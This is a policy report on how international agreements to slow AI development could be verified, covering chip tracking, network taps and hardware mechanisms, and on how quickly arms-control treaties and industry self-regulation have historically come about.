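The inference-only pause is the easiest to check, because inspectors need to know only whether a chip is training a model, not why. The two floors and the pause with safety research are harder. A laboratory that trains a model to study deception also learns something about training models, and the chips look equally busy whatever the training is for. To check the lag, inspectors would need to know which model answered each request from the laboratory's own researchers, even if customers were using a newer one.

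The risk ceiling is the hardest term to check because nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without new safety work. At the assumed productivity of safety research, bringing it under the ceiling would take at least 17 months with all compute devoted to safety. At half that productivity, it would take at least 34 months, more than the 30 the scenario allows for all of development. An assessor who overestimated productivity by a factor of two might therefore approve a plan that could not work.

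Checking also gets harder as a pause goes on. If compute doubles every six months, a laboratory that would need half of its own compute to follow a racing laboratory's research path from the start of the pause would need only one eighth if it started a year later, and 1/32 if it started two years later. Inspectors who could notice the misuse of a tenth of a laboratory's chips would catch it after one year but miss it after two.

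Whatever rule an agreement sets, inspectors have to confirm that declared work took place as described and complied with the rule. They also have to rule out undeclared work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out this framework after a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It concludes that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checking, some based on equipment and some on people.

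### Finding the chips

A chip registry records who made each AI chip, who bought it and where it is. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This needs no new technology and could start immediately, but both governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Satellite images can provide some independent evidence without anyone's permission, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center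 Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several.

Servers around the world could also check where chips are by sending them signals and timing the replies. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A rival would learn only the chip's general location, which is less than an inspector would see by visiting the building. But Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before rivals could rely on this method.

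Parts of a registry may already exist. In January 2026 the United States began requiring chipmakers to verify certain customers' identities, as part of a policy of selling some chips to China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

### Checking what the chips do

The simplest way to enforce an inference-only pause may be to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions in text send out very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need to see the hardware and cables but not the code, so a rival would learn little about the models. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments by the Machine Intelligence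 Research Institute (MIRI) in which such limits distinguished training from inference. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype.

Checking most other rules requires records of the work itself. One method is to account for all the time the chips were available. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records cover 7 million of them, 200,000 are unexplained. A banned training run that needs a million chip-hours wouldn't fit into one month's unexplained hours, but it could be spread across five such months. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours over the whole agreement.

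The records would contain trade secrets and customers' data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a way to check them without handing them over:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through the data centre's cables.
2. The taps compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The rival receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
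3. The rival later picks some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed computer system, which re-runs the work.
4. The system gives the rival an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether the work used an approved model.

Random checks work well here because someone cheating in secret has to escape every one of them. If inspectors re-run 1% of the jobs and a cheat has falsified 300, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one falsified job. Cankaya's main worry is how inspectors should respond when a hash fails to match, which might mean cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. If they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they excuse too many, cheats can blame the equipment.

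Cankaya's design goals are for the system to use existing parts, cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and take weeks or months to install. Some of these goals will be easier to meet than others. Taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, but taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would probably have to be phased in.

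### Building the checks into the chips

Chips could keep the records themselves, using built-in security features or a secure processor attached to each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that they could report how much compute or what data a training run used without revealing the model's weights. This could give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work of any technical method, while revealing very little to a rival.

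Basic security hardware is already on sale, because companies want to protect data they process on rented computers. But hardware that keeps out ordinary thieves may not keep out a government that owns the building where it's installed. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one type of attached processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building security features into the chips would take longer, since new AI hardware takes years to develop. Owners might also have to replace chips that can't be made secure.

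Both countries would also need to trust the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests giving each device two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen finished devices. If a saboteur has altered 1,000 devices, inspecting one in every thousand devices gives a 63% chance of examining at least one altered device.

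Some proposals would let governments stop chips remotely as well as monitor them. That would make an agreement easier to enforce, but a country would be reluctant to run its economy on chips that a rival could turn off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Asking the people who do the work

A large secret AI project needs many skilled staff, and any of them might reveal it. Inspectors could interview employees and compare their accounts, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though it's unclear how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff and punishes leaks. Employees may also know things that instruments can't measure, such as whether a "safety" project is really capability research. Because employees could also reveal trade secrets, Baker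 and colleagues would limit what they may report and keep the reports confidential.

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the other side's consent. But third countries can't easily check that evidence, so an accusation based on it may not persuade them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines most of these tools. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them.

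The upper limit on training, 10²⁴ operations, is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model and less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Better algorithms would still weaken the limit. If their efficiency keeps tripling each year, a training run at the limit two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today.

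The draft's ban on algorithm research is hard to enforce, because a researcher can have a good idea without using many chips. The treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban, which is probably its weakest point. Cankaya objects that limits on total compute show little about whether a laboratory follows other rules, such as using only approved models. This objection matters less for a treaty meant mainly to stop large training runs.

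Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically adequate if countries adopted it today, but that further AI progress could make it less adequate.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to develop AI together at a controlled speed. Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (*AI 2040*).

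Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would check an agreement. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, which each side could audit. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips this way, and thinks the equipment for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to develop. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. They would stop in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.

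The plan assumes that China has hidden the missing 1.5% and is using it to build the most dangerous AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. So the agreement can work even if some chips stay hidden, but it has to achieve its purpose within that time.

Technical progress sets the other deadline. Within a few decades, it may be possible to train a dangerous AI on the kind of computers a university owns, and then no registry could keep track of everyone able to do it. Consumer devices are not yet a serious loophole. Training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten, and even China couldn't use that many in secret. Plan A includes the option of taxing or redesigning consumer chips if production approached twice its current level.

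The ten-year estimate is much less certain than the existence of a deadline. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's developers, says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very unsure. A passage of the plan quoted in the comments gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that a Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could hide without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. This range assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The commenter who quotes the passage asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to develop. A project that rediscovered them could need much less than ten years.

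### How ready the tools are

The published lead times run from weeks to years, partly because some cover installation and others cover development. Cankaya gives weeks or months for installing equipment that someone has already designed and tested. Plan A gives one to two years for developing such equipment, and Scher and Thiergart give two years. Scher and Thiergart also expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research.

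These estimates all assume that people are doing the work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says that "by some optimistic measures" barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It wrote after the employees' letter of July 2026 that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes, so two years of development may have hardly begun.

Engineers in the field are more hopeful. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies build these tools, so they know them well but also have an incentive to be optimistic. Their progress is consistent with IFP's assessment, since a pilot on one rack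 falls far short of a system that a hostile government can't fool across hundreds of data centres.

IFP wants the US government and industry to close that gap through a joint research consortium. The consortium would build a fully verifiable data centre and lend hardware to researchers, who struggle to afford racks that can cost over $3 million each. It would also hold a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The contest would provide evidence of how often cheating succeeds, which the field lacks.

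The available tools also limit which rules countries could adopt. IFP thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on mass inspections or on shutting down data centres. Those methods could enforce a pause but not a nine-month lag or a minimum share for safety research, so "pacing" might in practice mean stopping. Negotiators who want a milder rule have to wait for better tools or accept weaker assurance. Engineers also need negotiators to tell them what the tools should check. Amodo notes that some tools can check only one kind of claim, and asks governments and companies to decide which claims matter most.

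### Why a late start makes checking harder

Inspectors would have to find every AI chip sold before tracking began. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If inspectors traced 98.5% of that, the equivalent of 300,000 H100s would still be missing. These would be worth about $12 billion, at the price of roughly $40,000 per H100 that Astral Codex Ten gives. If tracking started only after the total had reached 80 million, tracing the same share would leave 1.2 million missing.

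Chips made after tracking starts don't add to the number missing, provided inspectors control the factories. If the world's total later reaches 200 million, the early start would leave 0.15% of it hidden, and the late start 0.6%. A late start also gives a secret project better AI to begin with. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that hidden projects become much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI can automate the programming in AI research. Its author thinks starting a year before that point, as in the scenario, looks much safer, and starting earlier would be safer still.

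For the same reason, Plan A would let monitored compute grow while holding back algorithms. A secret project may learn of new algorithms, but it can't easily get more chips, so it falls further behind as the declared data centres expand. Gan's model of a pause gives a reason to limit compute growth instead. In that model, a country openly abandons the agreement and uses its declared chips, and the more chips it has, the less time its rival has to respond. Slower chip production would therefore help against open abandonment, but it would leave a hidden project with a larger share of the world's compute.

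## How quickly states have reached arms-control and environmental agreements

Governments have often negotiated limits on dangerous technologies with rivals they expected to cheat. Most of the best-known agreements since 1945 took between five and twelve years from the first formal proposal to when they became binding. The formal talks often took less than half that time.

### Nine attempts

For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) collected dates for ten arms-control treaties and interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts. The table combines some of those dates with others from the diplomatic record.

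| Agreement | First formal proposal | Talks began | Signed | In force | Years from proposal to force | How parties check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (international control of atomic energy) | June 1946 | June 1946 | never | never | – | International inspectors (planned) |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (no nuclear tests except underground) | May 1955 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 8.4 | Each side's own instruments |
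| Non-Proliferation Treaty (no new nuclear powers) | October 1958 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 | Inspections of states without nuclear weapons |
| SALT I (caps on missile launchers) | January 1964 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 8.7 | Satellites and other national means |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1984 | January 1993 | April 1997 | about 29 | Inspections by a dedicated organisation |
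| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5.7 | No inspections |
| INF Treaty (no land-based intermediate-range missiles) | December 1979 | October 1980 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 8.5 | Inspections |
| Montreal Protocol (limits on chemicals that destroy ozone) | 1983 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | about 6 | National reports and measurements of the air |
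| New START (caps on American and Russian strategic weapons) | April 2009 | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1.8 | Inspections |

The eight finished agreements took a median of about eight and a half years, though the talks themselves took a median of only about three. Ratification adds to the delay. In a list of treaties compiled by the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, those outside intellectual property took a median of about 1.8 years to go from agreement to entry into force, once a misprinted date for the treaty banning landmines is corrected.

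In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority could have sent inspectors anywhere, no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and controls afterwards. Neither side gave way, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, about three years after the proposal, ending the chance to control atomic weapons while only one country had them.

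The table includes one failure, and only because it is famous. Signed treaties have recorded dates and texts, but many failed attempts end without anyone recording when. Bennett chose treaties partly for their many ratifications and good compliance, and acknowledges that the findings are more detailed about success than failure. If two proposals failed for every one that succeeded, the median proposal would never have become a treaty. The figure of eight and a half years therefore measures how long successful proposals took, not how likely a proposal was to succeed.

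### The Partial Test Ban

The Soviet Union proposed a ban on nuclear tests on May 10, 1955, as part of a general disarmament plan. The United States rejected it because it included no inspections, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out which nuclear tests monitoring could detect. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then suspended testing and opened talks on October 31.

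*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts the treaty talks from declassified documents. The main dispute was over underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It asked for about 20 visits a year and later treated 8 to 10 as sufficient. By 1963, President Kennedy would have considered five or six. The Soviet Union offered three, then none, then two or three.

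Events outside the talks also delayed them. The negotiators had narrowed their differences by the spring of 1960, but on May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of an agreement at that month's summit disappeared. The moratorium collapsed in September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 while the talks continued.

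The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments keener on a test-ban treaty, but they still disagreed on the number of inspections. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev later accepted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. On the first day of talks, July 15, he withdrew his offer of inspections. The American and British envoys said they would settle for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. The parties initialled the treaty on July 25 and signed it on August 5, and it took effect on October 10.

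Burr and Montford note that the United States had suggested a ban in the same three environments in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but that Khrushchev had rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. By then he was quarrelling openly with China, which was developing its own bomb. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty that most countries would sign, leaving China isolated.

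How long the treaty took depends enormously on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Time until signature |
|---|---|
| First suggestions of a separate test ban, which the United Nations dates to 1954 | about 9 years |
| Soviet proposal, May 1955 | 8.2 years |
| Geneva talks, October 1958 | 4.8 years |
| Moscow talks, July 1963 | 21 days |

The Moscow talks that produced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty were quick because the parties had already spent years learning what they could detect and what they would never agree on, and because they left out underground tests, the hardest part. Bennett's database dates both the first suggestion and the first formal proposal to 1963, which leaves out those earlier years and makes the treaty look like one of the fastest in history. The parties went on testing underground routinely and kept developing new weapons. States didn't sign a complete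 test ban until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

### SALT I

The United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles in January 1964. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, by July 1968 the American and Soviet governments had agreed to hold talks, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August and the talks didn't start until November 1969. The talks took two and a half years. Meanwhile, the number of Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500.

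One result was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. The other was a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and engineers had learned to put several on one missile, each aimed at a different target, a technology called MIRV. The last three rows of the table are American government estimates of strategic warheads.

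| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers allowed | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed, if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
| Warheads, mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Warheads, September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 |
| Warheads, January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The combined number of US and Soviet warheads grew by 43% during the five years of the SALT I agreement and had nearly doubled by 1981. The follow-on treaty, SALT II, restricted multiple warheads only moderately, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

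Delay was partly to blame for the failure to ban MIRVs. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* says the United States successfully tested them during the year lost after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. If talks had begun in 1968, a ban on testing might have stopped MIRVs before either side mastered them. But the United States may not have wanted a ban. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay by a participant in those decisions, explains that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme with which Washington could answer the Soviet build-up.

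The limits also depended on what each side could verify. Satellite images showed how many silos the other side had but not how many warheads each missile carried, so the negotiators limited silos, and both sides put their effort into fitting more warheads on each missile. AI developers could get around a cap on pretraining loss in a similar way, by improving their models through reinforcement learning instead.

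SALT I did stop the growth in launchers, and without it both countries might have built more launchers as well as more warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. FAS describes the Interim Agreement as a holding action meant to give negotiators time for a fuller treaty, but that treaty came seven years later and the US Senate never approved it.

### The Montreal Protocol

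In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, states signed a binding agreement to limit CFCs.

States agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals in two steps. Talks under the UN's environment programme started in 1982, and the Nordic countries proposed limits the next year. But the first treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, required little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Talks on limits began in December 1986, and states adopted the Montreal Protocol nine months later.

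The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak to protect the ozone layer. Developed countries agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 the parties decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could move this fast because the protocol lets a large majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind every party about six months after official notice, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes longer because countries have to ratify the amendment.

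This is probably the most useful precedent for a technology that changes quickly, since the negotiators didn't have to get the numbers right the first time. But CFCs were unusually easy to regulate. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air without visiting factories. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

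Climate negotiators copied the two-step design with less success. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect only in 2005 and never included the United States. Fossil fuels were far harder to replace than CFCs. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend that the first treaty, including any convention on AI, contain specific obligations wherever states already agree.

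### When inspections are themselves a threat

States rarely agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement could leave both sides better off by saving each the cost of an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. They argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who can see whether a country is arming can also see how to defeat it.

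In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Ignoring discounting over a single short period, the first state keeps to an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces new weapons within the period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if the agreement simply collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. S is the total the two states save by having an agreement, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The cheating state loses that reward if monitoring exposes its effort. It also loses the reward if the effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious.

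Suppose S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.1. If a secret effort to arm has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring must have at least a 39% chance of exposing it. If the state can arm faster, with a 20% chance of success per period, that minimum rises to 94%.

Beyond some point, openness also undermines an agreement, because the monitoring state learns so much about the other's defences that it would rather attack, or start an arms race from a better position, than keep the agreement. Suppose that point comes at a 60% chance of detection. Any level of monitoring from 39% to 60% would then work in the first case, but no level would work in the second. Gan's model of an AI pause has similar lower and upper limits, but its upper limit comes from the cost of monitoring.

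Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

They test the argument on three periods:

- *Iraq, 1990–2003.* Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections until the war. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have helped his enemies find him.
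- *Between the world wars.* The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see. They didn't limit armies or air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly serve a war. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain refused them, partly because they would have discovered how few supplies it had.
- *The Cold War.* The 1964 freeze proposal failed and SALT I succeeded, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles (1980–83), the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. In the second round (1985–87), it proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The INF Treaty followed.

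The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That makes the problem important, but solving it would not necessarily have prevented all of that spending.

Other scholars put more weight on what states want. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or keep the peace. Cameron (2020) thinks, in *What History Can Teach*, that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that arms control fails because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to change it. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state bent on superiority should prefer to get it with as few resources as possible, so ambition alone doesn't explain why states choose an arms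 race over a bargain. That reply works if both sides roughly agree on who would win the race, but a state that is much more confident of winning than its rival thinks it should be may see nothing to gain from a bargain.

The test ban supports part of Coe and Vaynman's theory. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". That explains why the treaty left out underground tests, but not why it took until 1963, since the version that needed no inspectors had been on offer for four years. The timing of the INF Treaty is also ambiguous, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power just as the second round of talks began, and a leader who wanted an agreement had reasons to reconsider the risks of inspection. The theory seems better at predicting which limits states can accept than when they will accept them.

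### What makes talks faster or slower

Crises can speed up or delay agreements. The ozone hole and the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments towards agreement by making the shared danger vivid. The U-2 incident and the invasion of Czechoslovakia held up talks by making governments angry with each other. An AI accident might therefore speed up an agreement, while a cyberattack by one party on another would probably delay one.

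Negotiations usually take longer when more parties are involved. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements, which took an average of 28 months to negotiate. By their estimates, doubling the number of parties reduces the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36%, and including countries from different regions halves that chance. The first round of world trade talks had 23 participants and lasted six months, while the round that began in 1986 had 123 and lasted 91 months, though later rounds also covered harder subjects. The regional study included only talks that ended in agreement, so it can't show how often large groups give up.

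Even agreements between two parties can be slow. SALT I and the INF Treaty each took more than eight years from first proposal to entry into force. Who makes the first proposal may also affect the speed. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, examined 168 negotiations and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, negotiations on security took longer but those on other subjects took less time.

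*Existing ways to check compliance* save a lot of time. New START was the fastest agreement in the table partly because its negotiators could adapt the inspection system of an earlier treaty, START I, which American and Russian inspectors had used for 15 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention was the slowest, and its negotiators had to design inspections for an entire civilian industry. Bennett finds that verification provisions make a treaty less likely to be finished but more effective if it is. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such provisions and took less than three years to negotiate. Bennett's database lists no confirmed violations of it, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

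Substitutes make a limit easier to accept, though they may make it less effective. The chemicals that replaced CFCs did much less damage to the ozone layer. Moving nuclear tests underground greatly reduced fallout but allowed the arms race to continue. Multiple warheads replaced extra launchers, so both countries faced more warheads than before. Bennett also finds that a strong overlap between civilian and military uses is perhaps the best predictor of failure, and AI has more of that overlap than most weapons.

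*Domestic politics* affects an agreement's terms and how long it takes. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and in 1963 opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top military officers, could have defeated the test ban. They accepted it after Kennedy agreed to their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it seven weeks after the signing. Coe and Vaynman think such opposition often results from the inspection problem, because hawks have a strong case when an agreement can't be checked.

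Domestic opponents in other countries can also delay a treaty, because it takes effect only after enough states, including any it specifies, ratify it. The Biological Weapons Convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states it names, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect.

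Bennett finds that work on most treaties began years, and sometimes decades, before official negotiations. Experts defined the weapons or devised ways to check for them, and diplomats could use that work when an opportunity came. Bennett concludes that governments should keep preparing even when agreement looks impossible. In the terms used for AI, this means building coordination capacity early. With the test ban, for example, negotiators settled the text in only ten days once Khrushchev was willing, because scientists had established in 1958 that the banned tests would be easy to detect.

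## How quickly industries and scientists have restrained themselves

Companies and scientists can restrain themselves without diplomats or ratification, so they should be able to agree faster than states. A common objection is that their agreements are shallow because nobody can enforce them. Four cases allow a rough test of both claims. Molecular biologists postponed some of their own experiments in 1974, and American nuclear utilities created a joint inspectorate in 1979. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct in 1989, and makers of synthetic DNA agreed in 2009 to screen their orders.

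### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some worried that the new DNA might spread. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven colleagues at MIT to discuss the danger, and three months later the journal *Science* published the group's letter.

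That letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It was much more specific than the AI companies' recent calls for a joint pause, which include no condition for ending it.

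Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this presumably means that there were no known violations. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, about two years after the letter, and made them a condition of its grants.

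Laboratories had little to lose by waiting. The conference's summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), noted that the techniques had no practical application yet, so a laboratory that held back might lose a discovery but not sales. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public grants, and anyone who went ahead could hardly publish the results. Commercial pressure soon followed. Herbert Boyer, one of the letter's eleven signatories, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the NIH guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money.

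### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In April, utilities formed an oversight committee of eight senior executives. They then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which legally existed before the presidential commission on the accident reported that October, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

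INPO sends teams of experienced operators, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant. The utilities help write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. It keeps its reports confidential, which helps plant staff to be frank. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO raises the matter with the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new management or a shutdown, according to slides published by CSIS, an American think tank. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

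Two outside forces, insurance and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), make this pressure effective. INPO's ratings affect premiums, and under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners share the cost of an accident that exceeds one plant's own insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. The NRC can close a plant. INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

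Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The United States hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and the two effects are hard to separate.

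### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, including companies with good records. Canada's chemical industry introduced a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the American trade association adopted its own version in October 1989, nearly five years after the accident.

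The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Members had to work to reduce pollution, for example, but each chose its own target, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Every year members graded themselves and sent the results to the association. Nobody checked the grades, and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

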